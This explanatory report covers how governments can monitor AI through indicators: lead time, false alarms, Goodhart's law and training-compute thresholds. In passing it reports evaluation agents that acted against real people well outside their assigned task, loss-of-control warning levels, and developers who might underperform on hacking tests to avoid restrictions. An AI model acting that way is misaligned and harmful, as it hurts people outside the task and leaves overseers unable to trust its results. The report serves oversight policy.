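# Indicators a Government AI Monitoring Function Should Track

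## What it means for a government to monitor AI

A government monitors artificial intelligence (AI) when it measures AI systems, the resources that go into them and their effects often enough to notice changes. Governments have long monitored prices, employment and infectious disease this way, but they started later with AI. The British government still had no such capacity in July 2023, according to *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI.

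The basic unit of monitoring is the indicator, a quantity that someone measures repeatedly because changes in it help decision-makers understand something harder to observe. For instance, the UK's AI Security Institute estimates how far the best open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) trail the best closed ones in hacking ability. The lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and 4 to 7 months for two more recent models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Officials can use the lag to estimate roughly when a given level of hacking skill will reach people whom no company supervises, which they cannot observe directly. The decrease in the lag is more informative than either figure alone.

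Dangerous capabilities are abilities of an AI system that could enable severe harm, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the Trump administration had settled the details of voluntary tests to measure how well the most advanced American models can hack. The news came days after the developers Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Dangerous capabilities are hard to monitor because no specification lists them. For example, a model built to program well also becomes good at finding flaws in other people's programs. Someone has to test for such abilities or infer them from things that are easier to count.

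### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest of its time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it no longer is.

To train such a model, the developer first assembles an enormous body of text, code and images. It then runs a computation on thousands of specialised chips, often for months, which adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers (its parameters) until the model predicts that material well. Further training on chosen examples, graded answers and practice problems teaches the model to follow instructions and complete tasks. Throughout training, and more intensively towards the end, staff and sometimes outside evaluators test what the model can do and how it behaves. By then employees may already be using it inside the company to write software, run experiments or prepare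 data for the next model. Finally, the developer releases the model, which may mean offering it through an app or a programming interface, restricting it to selected customers, or publishing the parameters for anyone to download. These stages overlap, and developers keep modifying a model after its release.

Each stage produces different evidence. Training uses chips, electricity and money, some of which an outsider can estimate. Testing produces scores, which the developer may not publish. Internal use creates records that normally only the company holds. After release, anyone can try the model, and journalists and regulators start to hear about problems.

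### Measurement and monitoring

Much of this field's vocabulary comes from *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. They define monitoring as "operationalizing measurement over time", which means setting up a measurement so that it keeps happening and somebody uses the results.

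Their main illustration is face recognition. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and other companies and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its system in response. The next year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred face recognition systems, found significant demographic disparities and published about 1,200 further pages of technical analysis. Both were good measurements, but a government could not use either to tell whether the disparities had shrunk a year later. Someone would have had to keep repeating the same test on the systems then on sale.

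The Ada Lovelace Institute adopts both definitions and adds that the measurements must arrive in a common format. This consistency makes it possible to read a series as a trend, since a change of method halfway through looks the same as a change in the world. Consistent series can also be compared with each other. For example, Whittlestone and Clark suggest that a government might act to correct the balance if offensive uses of AI in computer security were developing much faster than defensive ones.

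In 2021, governments mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which the paper calls too ad hoc and too slow. It acknowledges that a panel can be the best option when little is known or a field has just changed quickly. But somebody must first notice that a panel is needed, and continuous monitoring would allow them to do that.

### What to track

The 2021 proposal starts with AI systems already on the market, which governments would test for bias, robustness (whether they stay accurate in unfamiliar settings) and abilities with both civilian and hostile uses. Where no usable test existed, governments would pay to have one developed.

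Whittlestone and Clark also suggest tracking research activity, reasoning that the technologies of the next few years are already attracting papers. Counting papers is cheap. Computer vision accounted for 31.7% of AI preprints on the main public server in 2020, and robotics and machine learning had grown fastest over the preceding five years. Scores on shared tests such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then give some idea of whether this research is producing results. Whittlestone and Clark argue that a government watching these figures could have investigated bias in face recognition before companies sold it widely. Their argument relies on hindsight, but it is plausible because face recognition research had been published openly for a decade.

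Technical maturity is a narrower measure of how close a capability is to working in a domain the government cares about, such as medical diagnosis or recognizing speakers by voice. Sometimes there is no good way to measure it. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon held a yearly contest in which robots picked items from shelves and stowed them, and each round showed how well current methods handled a real industrial task. Amazon then dropped the contest because, as the two researchers understood it, progress had been disappointing. Robotics has large consequences for jobs and military power, but it had few good indicators, mainly because physical trials are expensive and hard to compare between laboratories.

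The proposal also covers the inputs to AI development, especially computing power, data, talent and money, and who controls them. Developers need these inputs before they can train a system, so changes in them may appear earlier than changes in test scores, giving officials more time to respond but perhaps also more false alarms. The last two items are adoption across the economy and recorded cases of harm, which both describe systems people already use.

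### The comparison with inflation

To show that this kind of monitoring is not unusual for governments, Whittlestone and Clark point to inflation statistics, traffic counts and the health data gathered during COVID-19. The Ada Lovelace Institute develops the comparison with inflation, noting that a statistics office combines thousands of prices into a single estimate that the public can follow and that shapes monetary and fiscal policy. This work takes considerable resources, but hardly anyone considers it a waste.

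The comparison with inflation is a sound argument for regular measurement, but it is less helpful as a picture of the result. Chip purchases, test scores and accident reports have no common unit, so combining them into a single "AI rate" would obscure more than it showed. Inflation is also very nearly what policymakers care about, whereas most AI indicators are proxies, and their connection to what they stand for can weaken without anyone noticing. Finally, officials who collect prices in shops can generally see all they need to, because consumer inflation concerns what shoppers pay and they see the same prices as shoppers.

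### The customer's view and its limits

Whittlestone and Clark specify in a footnote that officials would analyse what is commercially available and would not seek more access to corporate information than a standard customer could expect. They make one exception, for national security, where they allow that companies and government might share confidential information about emerging threats. Limiting officials to a customer's access suited the problems they were considering, because face recognition, doctored video and recommendation algorithms were mostly products that companies had already released and a tester could examine.

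A customer, however, learns almost nothing about a model before its release. A model that is good at hacking acquires that ability during training. Before any customer-level indicator changed, thieves could steal the model, staff could misuse it, or it could do damage while running inside the company. A developer may also use an unreleased model to help build its successor, and the figures that would show how much it helps are internal to the company.

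In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute writes that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a recent incident in one of its own cyber tests, in which AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well outside their assigned task. It was one of several incidents across the sector in which agents did things during evaluations that their operators had not intended. A government that monitored only products and their customers would not have been watching the tests where these incidents happened.

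Within two years, Whittlestone no longer kept to the 2021 restriction. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, which Whittlestone wrote with Nikhil Mulani in June 2023, proposed that leading developers voluntarily report capability test results and computing requirements to the government, both before and during deployment. The reports would cover a small set of new models above some level of computing power or general ability. That same month, the British government announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give it early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes. In the United States, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to evaluations before deployment.

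Where companies consent, governments can now see more than a customer can. But a test shortly before release shows what the model can do at that point and provides little information about what the developer's staff did with it in the preceding months.

### Gaps that only government can fill

Many people outside government already monitor AI, and in 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed their work for gaps. Stanford University's AI Index was published annually, so parts of it were soon out of date. The research group Epoch kept a database of more than 500 notable models since 1950, with estimates of the computing power used to train them. It relied on what developers published and on its own inferences, and it missed unreleased models. The AI Incident Database drew on news stories and user reports, which cover spectacular failures more than small, pervasive ones. Some of these efforts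 depended on volunteers or small organisations that might stop at any time.

The outsiders lacked access, so more diligence would not have fixed most of this. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the computing power used in training, and how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. The Institute accepts that a company can have good reasons to withhold such details, but objects that the company alone then decides what public authorities know about the most advanced systems.

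Government could change that by having developers report the same basic facts in the same form, including the computing power behind a model and the origin of its training data, and by enlisting the cloud companies that rent out the computers. It could receive commercially sensitive material in confidence, since some details, such as the parameters of a powerful model, would be dangerous to publish. It could also work with other governments to compare countries, which the UK urgently needs because companies develop many of the most advanced capabilities abroad.

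The case for government monitoring is strongest where the information is confidential. It is weaker for computing power, which Epoch was already tracking and where the Institute suggested combining Epoch's data with official sources such as financial reports, import duties and export controls. The Institute's boldest suggestion for a pilot was for government to ask developers to give notice when they plan a large training run. The notice would arrive before the model existed, earlier than any customer-level measurement could. But the Institute admitted that nobody yet knew how much time a government would need to prepare, or what it could do with that time.

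### The bodies that do this work

The UK AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, studies the capabilities and effects of advanced AI and tests ways to reduce its risks. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the August 2026 incident and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST in the Commerce Department, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also takes part in the administration's scheme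 for testing frontier systems before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Unpublished results can still guide officials, but outsiders cannot check them or follow the trend. The center still issues guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until February on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

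The EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. These are models that can do a wide range of tasks, and they include frontier models.

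## What makes an indicator an early warning

An indicator gives early warning only relative to a particular event. It is leading if it changes before the event and lagging if it changes only afterward. For example, a new model's score on a hacking test becomes available after the model has acquired the ability but usually before a criminal has used it, so the score is a lagging indicator of the ability and usually a leading indicator of its criminal use.

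Officials therefore have to decide which event they want warning of before they choose indicators. The IMF (2009) gave this advice to governments trying to anticipate financial crises. After the emerging-market crises of the 1990s, economists had built models to detect sudden stops in foreign capital, because most of those crises had involved one. The 2008 crisis was a different kind of event with different precursors. It grew out of American subprime mortgages and lightly regulated shadow banks.

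An AI indicator could warn of at least three events: a model acquires a dangerous capability, people whom no company supervises get hold of it, or somebody suffers harm. A single scale can cover all three. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes warning levels from 0 to 5 for AI systems escaping their operators' control. At level 1, researchers have seen the worrying behaviour only in experiments. At level 2, isolated incidents have occurred in working systems, and level 4 includes measurable harm. The low levels could serve as warnings, but the high ones mostly record what has already happened.

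Lead time is the time between a signal reaching a decision-maker and the event it signals. It is harder to measure than it sounds, and the US National Weather Service published a misleading figure for years. In December 2022, its forecasters near Dallas warned of a tornado seven minutes after it had touched down, which most people would call a lead time of zero. The official figure was 2.65 minutes, because the service averages over every minute of a tornado's path, and places further along got some notice. The averaging is defensible, but Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, found that public documents still described an older method, which gave results about 0.85 minutes lower.

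### Missed events and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of events that an indicator signals in advance. The false alarm rate is the share of periods without an event in which it signals anyway. People often confuse this rate with the share of alarms that are false, which the Weather Service calls the false alarm ratio. The service's goal for tornado warnings is a ratio of 71% or less, so it accepts that most of them will be false alarms.

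Most indicators are continuous numbers, so somebody has to choose the reading that triggers an alarm. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but risks missing more events. *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, by Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, shows this with British data on how far lending relative to GDP has risen above its long-run trend. An alarm set at 9 percentage points above trend would have gone off within the three years before both the 1991 and 2007 crises, but would also have produced some false alarms. Setting it above 11.5 points would have removed some of those false alarms but missed the 2007 crisis. Two crises are very little evidence for choosing a threshold, and there are no past cases of catastrophic harm from AI.

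American forecasters seem to have made the same trade after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011. According to research that Bewley and colleagues cite, they began to demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning. False alarms fell slightly, but more tornadoes struck without a warning and people had less time to take shelter. Some years earlier, NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, had reported that emergency managers and the media found extra false alarms "tolerable" if warnings came sooner.

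For tests of AI models, sensitivity also depends on how far a model has passed the danger line. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place dangers on a single scale of severity and take as the result the most severe danger that any test detects. That result is a lower bound, since a model may be able to do worse things that no test caught. Suppose the tests are equally good all along the scale, with a detection rate r per unit of severity. If a model's true level is y and the line is at y*, the probability that testers have noticed the crossing is

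1 − e^(−r(y − y*)).

With r = 1, this gives zero at the moment of crossing, 39% when the model is half a unit past the line, 63% at one unit and 86% at two. Some delay is therefore unavoidable, and only better tests near the line (a larger r) will shorten it. The calculation is optimistic in assuming that tests never raise false alarms, since real tests can.

Whether a number is worth collecting also depends on its validity, its resistance to gaming, and the difficulty of collecting it. Validity is how closely the number follows the thing it stands for. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) often miss important capabilities, which makes it hard to translate a score into a level of risk. Resistance to gaming is how closely the number still follows that thing once somebody has a reason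 to push the number up or down. Collection takes money and staff, but for AI it is often harder to secure the legal power or goodwill needed to get the data at all.

### The argument for early warning

The case for building a warning system rests on four premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities have measurable precursors.
2. The precursors appear before the harm.
3. The signal reaches government with enough time to respond.
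4. Government acts on it.

The system needs all four to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all four would hold about 41% of the time.

### Whether precursors exist and come first

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) describes precursors as "but for" skills, without which a model could not perform the dangerous action. But some abilities seem to appear without warning. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) recounts that in 2022 Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in smaller language models and abruptly present in larger ones. Many readers took this as evidence that nobody could forecast such abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of the jumps disappear under a finer measure. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model that gets steadily closer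 still scores zero until its answer is perfect.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) builds on evidence that models of identical size, differing only in their random starting values, may either solve a task reliably or fail it completely, a difference that finer scoring does not remove. Its experiments used small models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. An official who knew only the size of such a model could not tell whether it would solve the task. But larger models succeed more often, so officials can use size to estimate how likely a capability is, even where they cannot use it to predict when the capability will appear.

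The same experiments suggest monitoring attention patterns, which are a model's tendencies to draw on certain earlier words when predicting the next one, because skills jumped when a model learned particular patterns. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked one such skill, copying a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, across saved training stages of public models. In one set of models, after about 1 billion tokens (word fragments) of training, the precursor measurement was about ten times its baseline while the skill was still almost absent, but the skill had appeared by the next saved stage. In another set, the precursor was present by 1 billion tokens and the skill appeared at 21 billion.

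That is good evidence that an ability that appears abruptly can have a gradual cause, but it covers only one simple skill in small models. Planning a cyberattack draws on many skills, so a precursor would be harder to identify. The method also needs repeated measurements during training, which only the developer can make or permit.

A precursor may go unnoticed until it is too late. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that people often discover unexpected capabilities after a system is in use. This suggests a weakness in current testing more than a lack of precursors, since there may have been earlier signs that testing missed. A capability discovered after release may also be found before it causes harm. For misuse by people outside any company's supervision, the best closed models are a precursor, because open-weight models match their hacking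 ability only some months later. For accidents inside a laboratory, there can be no time between the precursor and the harm, as in the UK AI Security Institute's August incident.

### Whether the signal arrives in time

Developers usually see a precursor before government does. In spring 2026 Anthropic slowed the release of its Mythos model because it found the model's hacking ability too hazardous. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) uses the case to argue for an AI threat fusion center. *The Closing Window* warns that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before government knew it existed. Even a legal duty to report may leave government uninformed. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a former US executive order on AI never required companies to run specific evaluations or report particular capabilities.

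There are proposals to fix this. IAPS's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* would create a clearinghouse to receive evidence of capabilities with both civilian and hostile uses and bring it to the right US agencies. Apollo Research wants developers to tell government institutes about a precursor as soon as they identify it. Either scheme would shorten the route, but some delay would remain, and the arithmetic is unforgiving:

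usable lead time = interval from precursor to event − time to measure − time to report − time to respond.

Suppose a precursor appears six months before the event. Evaluators test once a quarter, so two months pass before the next round of testing is finished. The developer takes another month to check the result, clear it with lawyers and send it to the ministry. That leaves officials three months of lead time, all of which they need to agree on a measure and put it into effect.

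Monthly tests would save about a month in this example, and a measure prepared beforehand that officials could apply in one month would save two. With annual assessments, the warning would come too late to be useful, because a precursor that appears at a random moment waits six months on average for the next round. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that annual assessments will be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. Faster development would also shorten the time between the precursor and the event. If that time fell to three months and the delays stayed the same, the response would take effect three months after the event.

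Bank regulators have worked through this problem in more detail. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, note that data arrive late, policymakers watch a trend for a while before trusting it, and banks get a year to comply with a demand for more capital. They conclude that a signal has to come at least one and a half to two years before a crisis. A signal can also come too early, because booms are popular and a regulator who intervenes long before anything goes wrong invites the argument that this time is different.

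An indicator can have high sensitivity and still warn too late to be useful. *What do EWIs tell us?*, from the Bank for International Settlements, counts a crisis as correctly predicted if the warning came at any point in the preceding three years. A warning one quarter ahead therefore counts as much as one eleven quarters ahead, even though it would be too late for any bank that needed a year to raise capital.

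### Whether anyone acts

Some warnings reach government but do not prevent the harm. The usual examples are Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 11, 2001. *From benchmark to threat model using capability trajectories*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes both to a failure to put existing signals together. The IMF gave a similar account of the 2008 financial crisis. Observers had noticed rising house prices but did not see how shadow banking could turn a fairly minor mortgage problem into a global crisis, so there was little incentive to act beforehand.

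Sarma and colleagues point out that AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached the ceiling of tests meant to stay difficult for years, but policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. They advise against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response, because the right threshold is hard to choose in advance and the right response depends on context. By contrast, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) supports "if-then commitments", which settle who will act and how without requiring anyone to predict when. The disagreement depends partly on how drastic the automatic step is, since few officials would object to a rule that a certain score leads to a second test.

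Hesitation can also be reasonable, because most alarms about rare events are false even when the indicator is good. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any quarter of a dangerous jump in capability. An indicator has a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Over 1,000 such quarters the results would be:

| | Dangerous jump | No jump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
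| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alarms, 40 are right, or about 30%. The indicator catches four fifths of jumps and raises a false alarm in only a tenth of the quarters without one, but those quarters are so much more common that most alarms are false. Catching every jump would raise the share of correct alarms only to 34%, whereas halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 46%. If only 1% of quarters had a jump, about 7% of the original indicator's alarms would be right.

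An alarm that is right 30% of the time is still valuable, because it raises the estimated danger from 5% to 30%, while a quarter without an alarm lowers it to about 1%. The share of false alarms, 70%, is also just within the Weather Service's goal for tornado warnings. But people respond to a tornado warning by spending a few minutes in the basement, while delaying a major AI release can cost a company a great deal of money. There is also a political risk, because a minister who has acted on two false alarms may not act on a third alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance that the first two alarms are both false is about one half.

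### Why easy numbers crowd out informative ones

A new monitoring office has to publish something, and investment totals, paper counts and public benchmark scores are available on its first day. The office may have to negotiate for years to get records of what an unreleased model did inside a company. By then, the public figures are long series that staff maintain, with regular readers and ministers who quote them, even though nobody has decided that these figures matter more than the company records.

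Ease of measurement can also affect which dangers a developer monitors. G42, an AI developer in Abu Dhabi, first identified candidate capabilities that included biological threats, cybersecurity and autonomous operation. It then chose among them by potential impact and by "how feasibly they can be measured and monitored" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Its initial monitoring list included biological threats and offensive hacking, but not autonomous operation. Feasibility may not have been the reason, but a developer that applies this criterion will tend to leave out the dangers that are hardest to test.

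An indicator that is easy to measure can receive a high rating that does not reflect how well it predicts. Sarma and colleagues, for example, rate trends in computing power and capital investment "high" for robustness, which covers how consistent and independent a signal is. They state that the rating does not cover predictive accuracy, and they call computing power necessary but not sufficient for capability.

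Public numbers are also vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) traces to Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on monetary policy. Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. The paper quotes Marilyn Strathern's general form from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes the mechanism in AI as a weakening correlation. A benchmark score is informative while it moves with the underlying ability, but once developers optimise for the score, it increasingly reflects that optimisation instead.

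GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 on MMLU, a set of exam questions across 57 subjects, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. After that, the leading models' scores were so close that the test could barely rank them. Some of the rise surely reflected real improvement. But when researchers hid an answer option, GPT-4 could guess it 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions were in its training data. Meta went further on a public leaderboard by entering a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversational style and differed substantially from the one it released.

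In those cases the developers wanted high scores. If a high score on a hacking test brought restrictions, they would want a low one, and the easiest way to get it would be to test half-heartedly. A government that attaches consequences to an indicator should expect developers' incentives to reverse in this way, and an indicator that was reliable when nobody cared about it may become unreliable.

One way to keep a list of indicators manageable is to ask whether any reading of each indicator would change a decision. In the worked example above, the chance of the dangerous jump is 30% after an alarm and about 1% after a quarter without one. Suppose a protective measure would prevent a loss of 100 if the jump occurred. The measure is worth taking after an alarm if it costs less than 30, but after a quarter without an alarm only if it costs about 1 or less. The decision on a measure that costs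 10 therefore depends on the indicator. The indicator does not affect the decision on a measure that costs 0.5, which is always worth taking, or one that costs 50, which is not worth taking on this alarm alone. Similarly, Drehmann and Juselius conclude that if a signal carries no information, the policymaker should either always intervene or never intervene.

Computer vision's share of AI papers is a poor indicator by this test, because it is hard to name a percentage at which a minister would act differently. The open-weight lag in hacking is a good one. If it fell from six months to two, the agencies that protect hospitals and power grids would have to fix known flaws much sooner. Sarma and colleagues would object, correctly, that indicators also give people a shared vocabulary and a structure for continuing assessment, without committing anyone to a response. Background figures can also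 help to interpret other indicators. But any indicator could have these benefits, so they are no help in deciding which ones deserve scarce staff.

### Four questions for every indicator

These properties reduce to four questions, which the open-weight lag can illustrate.

1. **What does it measure?** The answer should name both the number and the thing it stands for. For the lag, the number is a gap in test scores and the thing is the spread of hacking skill.
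2. **How early does it move?** This needs a named event and an allowance for delays. If the lag is six months and officials learn of a closed model's ability two months after its release, four months remain for the response.
3. **How does it fail?** An indicator can miss events, raise false alarms or yield to gaming. An open-weight developer that trains its model on the test questions would make the lag look shorter than it is, and a company that keeps its strongest model out of testing would do the same.
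4. **Who holds the data?** Officials can test an open-weight model without asking anyone. The closed model's score depends on the company, which has to grant access early enough for the comparison to be useful.

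## Training compute

Training compute is the total number of FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) used to train a model. It differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. One A100 running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The largest training run whose size is public used more than two million times as many.

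### Two ways to estimate it

One formula starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two are for multiplying by the parameter and adding the result, and about four are for working out how to adjust the parameter. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls this the standard approximation and applies it to more than a dozen open models. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. For those, only the active parameters count.

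The other formula starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × time.

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in useful work. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for both estimates. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta used up to 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, at roughly 40% utilization. At that utilization, 16,000 chips perform about 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP per second and would need about six million seconds, or 70 days, to reach the same total.

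Outsiders rarely have such good information. In a 2026 analysis of development costs, Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 15% to 35% for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Someone who knew Meta's chip count and the 70 days, but had to guess utilization from that range, would have estimated Llama's training compute at between 1.4 and 3.3 × 10^25, and even the top of that range is too low. The first formula is also becoming harder to use, because developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

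Where both formulas fail, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For models with published figures, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European legal threshold of 10^25, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. Even an accurate estimate of this kind cannot provide advance warning of a capability, because the model must already have the capability before anyone can score it.

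### Thresholds in law

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold as posing systemic risk. The EU AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

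California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. At the federal level, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the same threshold and required companies to report training runs above it that they were conducting or planning. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

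The public record gives only a minimum for how many models exceed each threshold. Epoch AI names 33 models at or above 10^25, none released after mid-2025, and another 22 that it could not rule out. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and gives no figure for eight models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would pass the threshold in the coming months, so the total is probably now well above 33. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

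The same list has two models above 10^26, both from 2025: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI at about 5 × 10^26, brings the total to at least three, and the actual total is surely higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Although this is a projection rather than a count, it is the best available figure for December 2026.

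Public estimates of training compute can differ widely, even for a well-known model. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below California's threshold. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, implies 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, well above it. A regulator could ask OpenAI, which knows the actual figure.

### The case for compute as an early warning

A developer has to decide the size of a training run before it begins, because the size determines how many chips to reserve and for how long. Before training its 405-billion-parameter model, Meta also predicted how the model would score on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. It trained small models on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and fitted curves to the results. The prediction extrapolated over nearly four orders of magnitude in compute and was only slightly too low.

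By tracking compute, officials can learn about a model before it exists. Under GovAI's proposed reporting scheme, developers would ideally report a run's planned compute, duration, chips and location at least a month before training. For Llama, a month's notice plus a 70-day run would have given officials more than three months before pre-training ended, just enough for the three-month response in the previous section's example. With a month's notice, the total warning time could not be much longer than ten months, since Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make no economic sense. Training runs had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and would reach that limit around 2027 if the trend continued.

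Large runs are also hard to hide. They occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and the companies that rent out those chips can confirm a customer's usage without seeing the model. A developer could stay under a threshold by training with less compute, but Heim and Koessler point out that this would usually produce a weaker and so less dangerous model.

Their argument depends on the link between compute and capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as training compute grows. The evidence is strong for models built the same way, as Meta's forecast shows. But a regulator has to compare models from different developers and years, and the link is much weaker across those models.

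### The DeepSeek test

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a mixture-of-experts model called V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first formula gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones. The hardware figures support this. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed. For those chips to perform 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, they would have had to run at about 35% utilization, which is plausible.

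V3 nevertheless performed about as well as models trained with far more compute. The scores below are for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and come from the DeepSeek and Meta papers, whose test settings may differ.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 59.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 51.1 |
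| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 53.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | 59.4 |

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly or wholly from benchmark scores, so only the comparison with Llama is reliable. Training Llama took more than eleven times as much compute.

DeepSeek then trained V3's base model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. For the experimental version, R1-Zero, this took 512 chips about 198 hours, about 4% of the chip-hours spent on V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished model, R1, took about another 80 hours. Even if the chips had worked as efficiently as in pre-training, the total for V3 and both R1 versions would be about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

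An official watching for training runs above 10^25 FLOP would therefore have had no warning before either model appeared. Kimi K2, from another Chinese developer, also took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, according to *How to update if pre-training is dead*.

How serious the miss was depends on what the monitoring function was meant to detect. OpenAI had released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, four months before R1, and Epoch AI believes o1's training compute was above 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold could therefore have drawn attention to the company that first developed this ability, but it gave no warning that anyone would soon be able to download a model with similar ability.

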